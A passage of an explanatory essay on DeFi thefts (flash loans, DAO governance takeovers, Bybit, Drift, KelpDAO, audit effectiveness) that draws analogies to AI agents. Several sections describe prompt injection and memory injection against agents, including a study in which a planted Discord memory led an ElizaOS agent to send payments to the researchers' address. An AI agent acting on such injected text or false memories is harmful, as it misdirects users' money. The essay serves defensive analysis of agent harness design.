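Protocols have adopted many of these defences, and losses from flash-loan attacks have fallen sharply. Blockport's *DeFi hacks dip but one bug drained $128M on six chains* summarizes an industry review that put these attacks at 54% of DeFi losses in 2020 and under 1% in 2025. It attributes the decline to time-averaged prices, outside price feeds, reentrancy locks, and designs that assume an attacker can move prices within a transaction.

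The decline is probably real, but the figures are shares of a total that changed a great deal, and they depend on how the review sorted the thefts. It attributed 89% of losses in 2025 to errors in a protocol's own logic, about 8% to stolen keys and about 3% to bridges, which move assets between blockchains. Because these three categories cover all the losses, a theft that used a flash loan to exploit a rounding error would presumably count as a logic error, so the figures don't mean that attackers have stopped using flash loans. The figures also don't cover price manipulation with the attacker's own money, which is how Mango lost its assets.

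### Is prompt injection the same kind of attack?

An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page resembles a lending contract that accepts a manipulated price. Both need outside information that strangers can influence, so an attacker can use their authority without changing the software or stealing a password.

For both contracts and agents, authenticating the source of an input does not make the input safe to act on. A contract that verifies signatures on price reports can reject a forged one, as Hydration should have done. Verification would not have helped Mango, because its prices came from the right exchanges and described real trades. An agent can confirm that an email came from a known customer, which stops strangers from impersonating that customer. But the customer may have written a prompt injection into the email, or pasted in someone else's text without reading it.

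Most of the defences depend on a price being a number. A contract can compare two prices, take the median of five, or reject one that is too large. Nobody can average five web pages or take their median, and an instruction in one of them to forward the user's mail may not stand out from the ordinary text around it.

Checking a fact in several places makes an agent less likely to believe a false claim but more likely to encounter a prompt injection. Suppose each source independently has a 1% chance of being hostile. The median of five prices goes badly wrong only if at least three sources are hostile, which would happen about once in 100,000 times. But an agent that reads five pages has a 4.9% chance of encountering at least one hostile page, compared with 1% if it reads only one. The agent may not obey a hostile page, but the attack succeeds if it obeys even one.

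A false price can make a lending contract lend too much or liquidate the wrong person, but it can't add a function to the contract. Text can give an agent a new task, which the agent may carry out with any tool it has. For example, an agent asked to compare hotel prices could end up searching its user's email. The developers of a lending protocol can calculate the most a false price could cost them by adding up their borrowing caps. The same calculation for an agent has to include every permission it holds, even those the task doesn't need.

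Manipulating a price also costs far more than planting text for an AI agent to read. Eisenberg needed millions of dollars and risked other traders selling to him faster than he could buy. Averaging prices and using better markets work largely by raising the cost until the attack loses money. Writing a sentence on a web page costs almost nothing, and the attacker can try again with different wording, so defenders can't rely on making the attack too expensive.

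When a task needs only a few definite facts, though, developers can make the agent's position more like the contract's. Suppose an agent handles refund requests. One model, with no tools, could read the customer's message and pass on only an order number and an amount. The harness would reject anything else, look up the order in the shop's records and refuse to refund more than the customer had paid. An injection could still make that model pass on a false amount, but the harness can check and cap a number. This won't work for an agent that has to summarize the message or write a reply, because the user wants open-ended text.

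## How have voting powers been used to rob protocols?

Attackers have bought or borrowed enough votes to pass proposals that paid them. Others have persuaded honest voters to approve a proposal whose code did not match its description. In the cases below, the contracts counted the votes correctly and carried out the result.

### Token voting

In many protocols, users decide on changes and spending through a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. The fund that lost its ether in 2016 was the first attempt at one. A DAO issues governance tokens, each usually carrying one vote, and people trade them like company shares. It can't give each person one vote, because one person can open any number of blockchain addresses.

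Anyone with enough tokens can submit a proposal, which contains a description for people to read and code for the protocol to run. Token holders then vote, usually for several days. If most votes are in favour and the number of tokens voted reaches a minimum called a quorum, the contract runs the code. The code can do anything the DAO can do, including send all the DAO's money to one address.

An attacker can rob a protocol without breaking its rules. The rules let anyone buy tokens, submit a proposal and vote for it, and the contract doesn't check whether the proposal is good for the other holders.

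Suppose a DAO has issued a million tokens worth $1 each, and its treasury holds $200,000 in ether. If holders of only 5% of the tokens vote, an attacker who spends a little over $50,000 on tokens can outvote them all and take the $200,000. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, a 2024 survey by Feichtinger and colleagues, found that turnout did average 5% across the 26 DAOs it measured. One of them, Ampleforth, had a treasury that, excluding Ampleforth's own tokens, was worth about five times as much as all the tokens registered for voting.

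### Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a token called the Bean, meant to be worth one dollar. People who deposited Beans or certain other assets received voting power, called Stalk. An emergency rule let a proposal take effect before the normal vote ended if two-thirds of all Stalk supported it and at least 24 hours had passed since its submission.

On 16 April 2022 an attacker with a modest deposit submitted two proposals to Beanstalk. They looked like the same plan to donate 250,000 Beans to Ukraine, submitted twice by mistake. One did contain that plan, but the other pointed to an address that held no code yet. In notes from a town hall after the theft, Beanstalk's creators recall finding the proposals a little weird, because nobody on the development team had known about them in advance. They thought the voting system was secure and took no action.

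The attacker came back just over 24 hours later, and the previously empty address now contained code. In one transaction, the attacker took a flash loan of about $1 billion, deposited the money, received two-thirds of all Stalk, voted, used the emergency rule to run the proposal, emptied the protocol and repaid the loan.

Beanstalk's 24-hour delay did not help because it came before the vote. People had a day to inspect code that wasn't there yet, and the deciding votes took effect immediately. In a summary quoted in CoinDesk's *Attacker Drains $182M From Beanstalk Stablecoin Protocol* (2022), Beanstalk blamed the way the protocol measured voting power, which did not account for flash loans.

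Two years earlier, in February 2020, Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues had warned the lending protocol Maker that an attacker could use a flash loan to take over its voting (*The Decentralized Financial Crisis*, 2020). Three days after they explained the role of flash loans, Maker announced a 24-hour timelock. The timelock was as long as Beanstalk's delay but came after the vote, so borrowed votes could no longer take effect within the transaction that borrowed them.

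The protocol lost about $182 million, but Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about $77 million. The creators explained that the larger figure included Beans at their value before the attack, while the smaller one counted only other assets. Beans lost most of their value within hours, so the attacker could not sell the stolen ones for anything near a dollar each, and roughly $100 million of what users lost went to nobody.

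Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, said the exploited code differed from the code it had reviewed. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the developers disputed this at a town hall, saying the emergency function had been there since launch.

### Build Finance and Tornado Cash

An attacker took over Build Finance, a DAO for funding new ventures, without using a flash loan or hidden code. On 9 February 2022 the attacker, who had accumulated a large number of tokens, proposed taking control of issuing new ones. Somebody raised the alarm in the DAO's chat channel, and voters defeated the proposal. The next day the attacker moved the tokens to a different wallet and submitted another proposal, which passed because the other members didn't notice it. The attacker then issued more than a billion new tokens and traded them for the other assets in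 exchange pools, making about $470,000.

In May 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The proposal closely resembled one that voters had already accepted, but it also contained a function that let the attacker delete the approved code and replace it with different code. Voters were paying attention, but they still approved it. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023), the attacker gained 1.2 million votes this way and took 483,000 of the DAO's tokens. Fortune (2023) put the loss at more than $1 million. The attacker then proposed returning control, and on 26 May voters agreed by 517,000 votes to none.

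At both Beanstalk and Tornado Cash, the proposal gave an address where the code would be, and the code at that address changed after people had looked. The same gap between checking and acting affects browser agents. A protocol can partly close this gap by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the code before the vote and refusing to run anything that doesn't match. Voters still have to read the code, which most don't do.

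### How common are these attacks?

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 attacks and other incidents from 2016 to early 2024. Half involved someone who acquired or already held many tokens. Nine exploited voters' behaviour or the websites they voted through, nine exploited faulty code, and four involved bribery. The counts add up to more than 28 because eight incidents combined methods.

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reviewed the same 28 cases in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) and judged that a change to the voting system would have prevented 16. Six of those came from bugs in the voting contracts. In the other ten, someone acquired enough tokens to attempt a takeover, and five of those attempts failed.

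Beanstalk's loss was exceptionally large. Yuan Finance lost about $280,000 in 2021 to an attacker who had bought 4% of its tokens. Synthetify, whose DAO had been inactive for months, lost about $230,000 in October 2023. Its attacker had spent two months submitting more than 20 meaningless proposals and found that nobody else voted on any of them. Both losses were small compared with the thefts in earlier sections, but large for the DAOs involved. Feichtinger and colleagues found that smaller DAOs were generally more exposed.

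### Snapshots, timelocks and quorums

A protocol can defeat flash loans by counting votes from a snapshot, a record of the tokens each person held at an earlier moment. The timing matters, though. In 2023 an audit of the voting system Snapshot X found that it counted the tokens people held just before somebody submitted a proposal. Only the proposer knew when that would be, so the proposer could borrow tokens for that moment while everybody else was unprepared. The corrected version counts tokens just before voting starts, which can be days after the proposal appears.

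Snapshots don't stop somebody who buys tokens and keeps them, as at Build Finance. They can also let people vote after selling their tokens, when they no longer have anything to lose. Beanstalk's current rules deal with this by counting only voting power that a voter held when the vote began and still holds.

A timelock after the vote lets users leave before a hostile change, but it doesn't cancel the vote. In October 2020, after Maker had introduced its timelock, another project used a flash loan to vote for a proposal it wanted to speed up, and the borrowed votes counted. Timelocks protect a shared treasury less well than they protect deposits, because no single user can withdraw the treasury. Somebody has to be able to stop the proposal during the delay. Pahari and colleagues' study included 24 DAOs that vote on the blockchain, and nine of them had no delay after the vote.

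A high quorum makes an attack more expensive, but if only 5% of tokens normally vote, a quorum of 20% would also block most ordinary proposals. A high quorum doesn't prevent a late surge of votes either. In July 2024, a disputed proposal at the lending protocol Compound received 82% of its supporting votes in the last 34 minutes and won by fewer than 50,000 votes out of more than a million. Two similar proposals had already failed, so opponents probably expected this one to fail too. Some DAOs now extend the vote if a proposal reaches the quorum late, and Lido accepts only "no" votes on the last day.

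### Do veto councils defeat the purpose?

Some DAOs give a small group, often a multisig, the power to cancel proposals. Pahari and colleagues credit trusted people with stopping all five of the failed takeovers, though ten cases are too few for a reliable success rate. Having such a group isn't enough by itself, since Yuan Finance had people who could have cancelled the malicious proposal but didn't.

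Indexed Finance had no such group when two attackers tried to take what remained of its treasury in November 2023. Voters narrowly defeated the first. Six days later, the second attacker bought so many tokens that opponents could not outvote them. By then the community had started voting on a proposal to lock the treasury forever, which would take effect before the attacker's proposal. Neither side wanted that outcome, so they negotiated, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The DAO then handed its treasury to a multisig controlled by former contributors.

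The objection to councils is that they bring back the trusted people DAOs were supposed to make unnecessary. In 2021 a proposal at the lending protocol Venus offered its supporters $29 million in tokens and won the vote. The developers cancelled it on their own authority, which protected the treasury but also showed that they could overrule any majority, including an honest one.

This is a real drawback, though a council that can only cancel proposals is much less dangerous than one that can also pass them. The curators in Buterin's 2016 essay had the same limited power. At worst, such a council can block every change, perhaps including its own removal. After the theft, Beanstalk went further and gave a multisig the sole power to carry out decisions, which also makes its members' keys worth stealing.

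Most DAOs already rely on trusted people. Half of the 48 that Pahari and colleagues examined voted off the blockchain and relied on somebody to carry out the result. Only 15 had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal.

### Who may instruct an agent?

The Beanstalk attacker held two-thirds of the votes for only a single transaction, which was enough to take everything. An agent can be even easier to take over, since a prompt injection requires no votes. Many agents also have a memory of notes and past conversations, which the harness copies into later prompts. An attacker who writes to this memory once may influence the agent long afterward. Researchers call this memory injection.

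*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) examines the problem in ElizaOS, software for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Each agent kept one memory for all its users and platforms. The researchers planted a false record in that memory through the chat service Discord. When a different user later asked the agent on X to make a test payment, the agent sent the money to the researchers' address.

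CrAIBench measures how often such attacks work in simulated tasks like transferring tokens, trading and voting in DAOs. Its main part has 135 tasks and 564 attacks. The researchers tested four models by placing the same malicious requests either in data that the agent looked up or in its memory. Requests in looked-up data almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but those in memory succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model tested.

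The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The benchmark also inserted the false memories directly, so it measured what happens after an attacker has reached the memory, not how often attackers can reach it. Even so, the difference between the two results suggests that a model that has learned to resist attacks from web pages may still act on false memories.

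Written warnings helped much less with false memories than with other injections. Even when the instructions told the agent to ask the user before any financial transaction, the most persuasive false memories often still worked. Training worked better. When the researchers trained a small open model on examples of memory injection, the attacks' success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. That test used only single-step tasks and the kind of attacks the model had trained on.

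The experience of DAOs suggests that an agent's harness should settle who has authority before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. The harness could record who the user is and what they have allowed at the start of a task, much as a snapshot records voting power before a vote, and ignore any attempt in later text to change this. It could also keep each user's memory separate, so that a stranger's message on Discord never reaches another user's task. If the user approves a payment, the harness should send exactly that payment, so that nobody can swap it after approval as the Tornado Cash attacker swapped the code.

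The analogy between smart contracts and AI models fails on how each decides whom to obey. Beanstalk's contract correctly counted the attacker's two-thirds of the votes. The fault was in the voting rule, and once developers correct a rule, the contract applies the new one exactly. A model instead infers from the text who is speaking and whose wishes matter. One sentence may be enough for an attacker to take control, or a hundred may fail, so nobody can calculate the cost of an attack as they can for a DAO.

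The harness can still require something it can check exactly before it sends money, such as a signature made with the user's key. But a false memory could lead the model to recommend a bad trade, and the user might sign it.

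## Why do the largest thefts go through keys and approvals?

A bug in a contract exposes only the assets that contract can reach, but a key or an administrator's approval may control everything an organization holds. In three thefts from Bybit, Drift and KelpDAO, attackers needed no contract bug and took about $2 billion by deceiving the people or systems that authorized payments.

### Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.46 billion in ether on 21 February 2025, the largest cryptocurrency theft at the time. The ether was in a cold wallet, one whose keys are kept offline. Bybit regularly moved ether from it to a wallet connected to the internet. The cold wallet used multisig software from a company called Safe, and each transfer needed three signatures.

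The attackers broke into Safe instead of Bybit. According to Bybit's forensic investigators, the attackers compromised a Safe developer's credentials (Bybit, 2025). They altered the web page where Safe's customers review transactions, so that it deceived Bybit's signers but worked normally for everyone else. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that the attackers kept to the developer's usual working hours and stayed undetected until the theft.

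The signers saw a routine transfer on the page, but the transaction they signed changed the upgradeable wallet's rules by pointing it to a contract the attackers had written. The wallet accepted the transaction because the three signatures were genuine. The attackers could then take everything in the wallet.

Signers normally keep their keys on small hardware devices, which can display a transaction independently of any web page. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructed what such a device would have displayed. The real and false requests differed, but both were mostly data that people can't read. Bybit had also signed a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type a month earlier. Some devices can't display such requests at all, so their owners must sign blind. Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis said in *Behind the Bybit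 Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues consider blind signing "highly likely to occur" and advise companies to plan for it.

Bybit's security depended on a supplier's web page as much as on its keys, because its signers relied on that page to see what they were approving. Six days after the theft, Bybit announced that it "is and remains 100% secure". That claim left out this dependence, although investigators had found no break-in at Bybit itself.

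Requiring three signatures helps much less when all three signers rely on the same display. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of approving a harmful request. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve about one harmful request in 8,000. But if one convincing false page deceives all of them, the second and third signatures add almost no protection.

### Drift

Drift, a trading and lending protocol on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. In its first statement, quoted in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026), Drift said that an attacker had rapidly taken over the powers of its Security Council. The council was a five-member multisig. Any two members could replace the protocol's administrator, and no timelock delayed the change.

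BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), published two days later, concludes that two members had signed harmful transactions in advance, after phishing or misleading requests. A signed Solana transaction normally expires soon if nobody submits it, but Solana also offers a kind that stays valid until someone cancels it, which is useful for people who sign offline. The attackers obtained signatures on transactions of this kind and kept them. On 27 March Drift changed the council's membership, which made those signatures useless, but by 30 March the attackers had apparently obtained two more. BlockSec suggests that the change may have helped the attackers, because members expect administrative requests during a handover.

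The attackers used the signatures on 1 April, about a minute after Drift had made a legitimate test withdrawal. As administrators, they made the protocol accept a nearly worthless token of their own as collateral, set its price themselves and borrowed real assets against it. Drift limited withdrawals, but an administrator could relax the limits, and the attackers did. They then emptied the protocol in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

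Drift later traced the attack back to autumn 2025. In an update quoted in *‘Six Months in the Making’* (Devitt, 2026), it said that people posing as a trading firm had approached its contributors at a conference that autumn, then kept meeting particular contributors in person at conferences in several countries. BlockSec's account starts in March because it relied mainly on blockchain records, which don't show in-person meetings.

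Approvals are more dangerous when they don't expire, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose attackers send ten deceptive requests to each of five council members, who each have an independent 5% chance of signing any one of them. If signatures expire quickly, the attackers need two members to sign in the same round, which has about a 20% chance of happening at least once in ten rounds. If signatures last, the attackers can combine signatures from different rounds, and their chance of success rises to about 67%. A timelock would also have helped, by giving Drift time to notice the change of administrator and block it.

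### KelpDAO

On 18 April 2026, attackers took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from KelpDAO's bridge. The rsETH token represents ether that customers have deposited with KelpDAO to earn returns. The bridge moves rsETH between blockchains by holding tokens on one and releasing them once a matching transaction on the other is confirmed. Blockchains can't read each other, so the bridge relies on outside verifiers for that confirmation. KelpDAO's bridge required only one verifier, run by LayerZero, the company behind the bridge's messaging system.

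According to LayerZero's final report on the theft, prepared with help from the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike, the breach began on 6 March, when an attacker deceived a LayerZero developer and got into the company's cloud systems. The verifier checked transactions by querying several servers, some run by LayerZero and one by an outside provider. The attacker took control of two of LayerZero's servers, which then sent false data to the verifier and correct data to the company's monitoring tools. The attacker also overloaded the outside provider, leaving the verifier with only the compromised servers. The verifier then confirmed a transaction that had never happened, and the bridge released the tokens.

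The verifier had several sources, but it kept working when the only independent one became unavailable. If it had stopped instead, the attacker could have delayed transfers but not forged one this way. Stopping would also let anyone who can overload a provider interrupt the bridge and annoy honest users, but that seems acceptable for a system guarding $292 million.

The theft spread to other protocols because the stolen tokens still looked valuable. According to OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack*, the attackers deposited 89,567 of them with the lending protocol Aave and borrowed about $190 million in ether. Aave's contracts also worked as written. KelpDAO's emergency pause limited the damage. By KelpDAO's account, the pause blocked two more forged transactions, worth over $100 million, that the verifier had already approved.

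The two companies disagreed about who had chosen to use one verifier. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, blamed KelpDAO for ignoring LayerZero's advice to use several. KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's default and that LayerZero's staff had approved it in private messages. yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* reports that KelpDAO also pointed to public data in which about 47% of 2,665 active LayerZero applications used one verifier. LayerZero says KelpDAO started with more than one and later reduced the number. An independent researcher cited in Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup It Blamed* could not establish the original setting, but noted that LayerZero had criticized its own default.

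On 8 May LayerZero (2026) admitted it had been wrong to let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, and said it had not checked what the verifier was protecting. It now refuses to be anyone's only verifier. Nearly half of the applications relied on one company's servers, so one customer's carelessness can't explain the arrangement, whoever chose the setting.

### Why the loss figures seem to disagree

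These thefts seem to contradict the industry review mentioned earlier, *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, which attributed 89% of DeFi losses in 2025 to contract logic and only 8.1% to stolen keys. The security company Immunefi compiled the review from data collected by the tracking site DefiLlama. FXStreet's *DeFi hack losses drop 80% from 2022 peak as security defenses improve* (2026) gives the first figure as 89.1%.

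Immunefi leaves out exchanges, including Bybit, because it wants to compare the safety of blockchains and the protocols on them. Its report gives enough figures to estimate the effect of adding exchanges. The table combines stolen keys with other infrastructure failures, such as break-ins to a company's servers.

| Cause of loss in 2025 | DeFi protocols only | DeFi protocols and exchanges |
|---|---|---|
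| Contract logic | $606 million (89%) | $606 million (24%) |
| Stolen keys and other infrastructure failures | $70 million (10%) | $1.67 billion (67%) |
| Other or unspecified | $4 million (1%) | $200 million (8%) |
| Total | $680 million | $2.48 billion |

The dollar amounts are approximate because Immunefi gives the exchange losses only as "over" a round number. The contract losses are the same in both columns, but their share falls from nearly nine-tenths to a quarter when the total includes losses from Bybit and other exchanges.

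Other publishers define DeFi hacks differently. Halborn's *Year in Review* includes thefts from the exchanges Nobitex and Phemex in its ranking of the biggest "DeFi hacks" of 2025. In Halborn's *Top 100 DeFi Hacks 2025*, incidents outside the blockchain account for 80.5% of the money lost in 2024. Immunefi's own totals also differ in scope. Its scoreboard lists about $1.2 billion in DeFi losses for 2024 and 2025 together. Another of its reports, covered in The Block's *Crypto hacks average $25 million as largest exploits skew industry losses*, gives $4.67 billion for the same two years, a total that presumably includes exchanges.

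The largest category of attack also depends on whether one counts incidents or dollars. DeepStrike's *DeFi Hacks Exploits Statistics* cites figures for the first half of 2026 from TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company. Of 207 hacks, 125 exploited smart contracts, or about 60%. Infrastructure compromises made up about 15% of the incidents but 76% of the losses.

*11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Tomás Rivas, 2026) reports a similar pattern in figures from the security company CertiK. CertiK counted 63 incidents in November 2026, which cost $268.2 million. The 34 it classified as exploits cost $21.5 million, while 11 wallet compromises cost $207.6 million. On average, a wallet compromise cost nearly 30 times as much as an exploit.

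One theft inflates that ratio. The largest incident CertiK recorded was the theft of $133 million from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which involved transfers from the bank's own account. The totals for the other categories are too small to include it, so CertiK must have counted it as a wallet compromise. Without it, the other ten wallet compromises total about $75 million, and the ratio falls to about 12. Wallet compromises still account for more than half of the remaining losses.

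A few thefts also dominate the annual totals. By 17 November, DefiLlama's *Crypto Hacks* had recorded $8.797 billion in losses from 351 incidents in 2026. The October theft from Binance accounted for $6.36 billion of this. Together with the Drift and KelpDAO thefts, it made up 79% of the year's losses, and none of the three began with a contract bug. DefiLlama's total for all years was $27.62 billion, of which it classified $9.307 billion as DeFi losses.

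DefiLlama's cause labels are less reliable than its totals. It filed a $40 million theft from the exchange Mercado Bitcoin under "Protocol Logic", although it describes the theft as the result of attackers compromising one of the exchange's systems. Anyone adding up losses by label would count that theft as a contract failure.

The 89% figure matters to a developer deciding whether to check a new contract for bugs, because contract bugs remain common and cause most losses within DeFi in some years. But the next billion-dollar theft is more likely to involve exchanges, keys and approvals.

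### Did safer code redirect the attackers?

Many people in the industry think attackers turned to people and infrastructure as contracts became harder to exploit. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) makes this argument, noting that neither Drift nor KelpDAO lost its money through a contract exploit. The argument is plausible because attackers who want a large sum will choose the easiest way to get it. DeFi losses fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $680 million in 2025, according to Immunefi, while exchanges had their worst year for stolen keys that year.

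The figures don't prove that one change caused the other. Stolen keys already caused 28.7% of DeFi losses in 2022, before contracts had improved so much, and their share within DeFi then fell to 8.1%. Immunefi attributes the fall to protocols guarding their keys better and attackers moving on to exchanges, where one deceived signer can release far more money. But Drift and KelpDAO then together lost $577 million in less than three weeks, equal to 85% of what all DeFi protocols lost in 2025.

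Who the attackers are may matter as much as how secure the code is. Investigators attribute all three thefts to North Korean groups, which can spend months deceiving a few people for one large payoff. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, therefore recommends treating hiring and high-risk approvals as core security measures. Less patient thieves may still prefer to look for bugs in small contracts, which would explain why exploits remain common and usually cause small losses.

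It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, as the code improves, a growing share of the remaining risk lies with the people and systems that can override it, because fixing the code doesn't protect them.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask their user for approval before doing something risky, such as paying a bill or deleting a file. Like Bybit's signers, the user then has to judge the action from a description on a screen. Whether the description is accurate depends on how the software produces it.

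If the model writes the description in an approval request, a prompt injection can corrupt both the action and its description. The user might read "pay the March electricity bill" and approve a payment to a stranger. The harness should build the request from the pending action itself, showing the actual recipient and amount. The harness should also decide when to ask for approval, because written instructions telling the model to ask often failed against false memories.

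An accurate description of a request may still be useless to the person approving it. Most people understand a long computer command no better than Bybit's signers understood the transaction data, and a short command can start a program whose contents the user never sees. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit would have been safer with a simpler wallet that could make only ordinary transfers, because a device could then have displayed every request in plain words. Agent developers can similarly limit what their tools do. A tool that only pays existing suppliers is much easier to describe than one that can run any command.

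The thefts show that approval can fail, but not how often, because investigators usually examine an approval only after something has gone wrong. For agents, the approval rate is easy to record but hard to interpret. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the user approves 990. The user may have refused the 10 harmful requests, or may have approved all of those and refused 10 harmless ones. To find out whether approval protects its users, a company would have to include test requests that users should refuse, with the action disabled, and count how many they refuse.

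A second reviewer helps only if it has independent information. A colleague or second AI model that reads the same misleading summary may make the same mistake. Bybit had an AI system for detecting suspicious withdrawals, but it didn't stop the theft. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems often look for unusual transactions, and that a transaction obtained by deception may look normal. A reviewer of an agent's payment could check the recipient against the company's list of suppliers, which the agent can't edit.

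The Drift theft shows the danger of permissions that last. An "always allow" button reduces interruptions, but clicking it also approves actions that nobody has thought of yet. A safer permission would cover one kind of action, up to a stated amount, and expire when the task ends. Some limits should also be impossible to change with a single approval. If an agent can ask its user to raise the spending limit, one mistaken click removes the protection, just as Drift's withdrawal limits disappeared once the attackers became administrators.

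Whoever can change the harness can bypass all of these measures. The thefts from Bybit and KelpDAO both began with a developer at a supplier, and a company that provides agents to thousands of customers has developers in the same position. An attacker who altered the harness could make it display one action and carry out another, even if the model resisted every prompt injection. Changes to the harness need at least as much protection as the largest payment the agent can make, including review by a second person who checks the actual code being released.

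## How much do audits reduce losses?

In the best available comparison, attackers had hit 4% of audited DeFi protocols and 15% of unaudited ones. Part of that gap probably comes from differences between teams that pay for audits and teams that don't, but nobody has measured how much. Auditing contract code also does little to stop attackers from stealing keys or deceiving signers, which caused most of the combined losses of DeFi protocols and exchanges in 2025.

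### What an audit covers

A developer who orders an audit gives the auditors a fixed version of the code and a list of the parts to examine, called the scope. The auditors work for an agreed time, then deliver a report listing the flaws they found, the severity of each and recommended repairs. Mansouri (2026), in *AI Smart Contract Audit*, describes eight audits by the security firm Dedaub. Each took two to four auditors between 4 and 30 working days, and the code ranged from a few hundred lines to more than 12,000. Together the reports listed 61 flaws of medium severity or worse.

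An audit's findings apply only to the version and scope that were audited, as Beanstalk's auditor pointed out after the theft. Auditors also concentrate on some kinds of flaw more than others. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, read 30 audit reports from six companies. Coding errors came up in 29 of them, but only 19 dealt with flaws in a protocol's design, such as relying on a price that an attacker can move. The second count may be too low, because auditors don't always list everything they checked. Design flaws played a part in 40% of the 181 incidents in the same study.

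In an audit contest, independent researchers compete for prize money by finding flaws within a fixed period. Code4rena, the largest platform for these contests, has run more than 450, according to *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026). After each one, experienced auditors and the project's developers decide which reports describe real flaws. High-risk findings are flaws that could cost users their assets. *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025) counted 1,361 of them in 352 contests between April 2021 and October 2024, or nearly four per contest.

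Audit contests pay for the flaws that contestants find, while audit firms usually charge for their staff's time. Contestants therefore have a reason to look for unusual flaws that a machine would miss, but none of them is obliged to read all the code in scope.

### Audited and unaudited protocols

Zhou and colleagues matched the 776 protocols that DefiLlama listed on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain with attacks up to 30 April 2022. Attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited protocols (4.09%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.49%) at least once. The researchers conclude that an audit can cut the average probability of an exploit by a factor of four, but they call this a rough approximation because it rests on only 56 attacked protocols. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, calculated from those counts, is about 2.3 to 6.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap,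 but its true size is uncertain.

A second analysis in the same paper seems to contradict the first. The researchers looked only at protocols that had suffered an incident and tested what made the harm larger or smaller, measuring harm by the money lost and the fall in the price of the protocol's token. Harm rose with the amount of money a protocol held and fell when the protocol reacted well, but there was no strong evidence that preventive defences reduced it. The p-value was 0.21, which means that if these defences had no effect, a link at least this strong would still appear in about one study in five.

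Both results can hold because the first is about how often attackers succeed and the second is about how much damage they do when they succeed. Suppose attackers rob 40 of 1,000 audited protocols and 150 of 1,000 unaudited ones, and take $5 million each time. The audited group loses $200 million and the unaudited group loses $750 million. A researcher who studies only the 190 victims will see no benefit from audits, because each victim lost $5 million, audited or not, and the protocols that audits saved are missing from the data.

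The p-value of 0.21 is also for a combined measure of prevention that covered both whether the protocol had an audit before the incident and whether it had an emergency pause. Combining the two could have hidden a benefit from one of them. And with so few incidents, a real effect could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

### What else could explain the gap?

Teams that pay for an audit probably have more money than teams that don't, and they may hire better programmers or test their code more thoroughly. These things would reduce attacks even if the auditors found nothing, which would make audits look more effective than they are.

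Differences in size probably make audits look less effective than they are. Audited protocols probably hold more money, which gives thieves more reason to attack them, so an audit that kept their attack rate down to that of small protocols would be doing some good.

The timing of the audit data biases the comparison in both directions. Zhou and colleagues compiled their list of audits on 20 June 2022, after all the attacks, so a protocol that ordered its first audit because of an attack counts as an audited protocol that was attacked. If this was true of 10 of the 23, the corrected attack rates would be 2.4% for audited protocols and 19.3% for unaudited ones, an eightfold gap. But protocols that survived also had more time to get an audit than those destroyed by a theft, and correcting for this would shrink the gap.

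The comparison also includes attacks that no review of the contracts could have stopped. Compromised keys or wallets were involved in 22 of the 181 incidents. A protocol counts as audited even if the auditors never reviewed the contract that failed.

Audits probably reduce losses, because auditors find flaws that could cost users their money, and developers can fix them before release. But an audit alone is unlikely to cut a protocol's risk by three-quarters, because audited teams have other habits that probably also reduce their losses.

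### What automated tools missed

Before language models could read code well, developers and auditors relied on programs that searched for known patterns of error. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (2023), Chaliasos and colleagues tested five of these programs on 127 large real attacks. Only 32 of the attacks involved the kinds of flaw the programs were built to find. The programs could have prevented 11 of those 32, or 9% of all the attacks, if developers had picked out the right warnings from among the false ones. Those 11 attacks caused $149 million in losses.

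Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by studying the flaws themselves. They judged that existing tools could not detect about 80% of exploitable bugs, according to *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities, Tools, and Benchmarks* (2024), a review of the field. The tools could detect errors that break a general rule, such as sending money before updating a balance, which allows reentrancy, or letting a number grow too large for its storage space. They could not check whether a program did what its business required, because no general rule can determine, for example, how much a lending protocol should lend against a thinly traded token.

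The same review found that researchers often tested tools on contracts written in an outdated version of Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, so good test scores meant little for current code. The 80% figure applies to the tools of 2023, and later tools could find more.

### AI agents that exploit contracts

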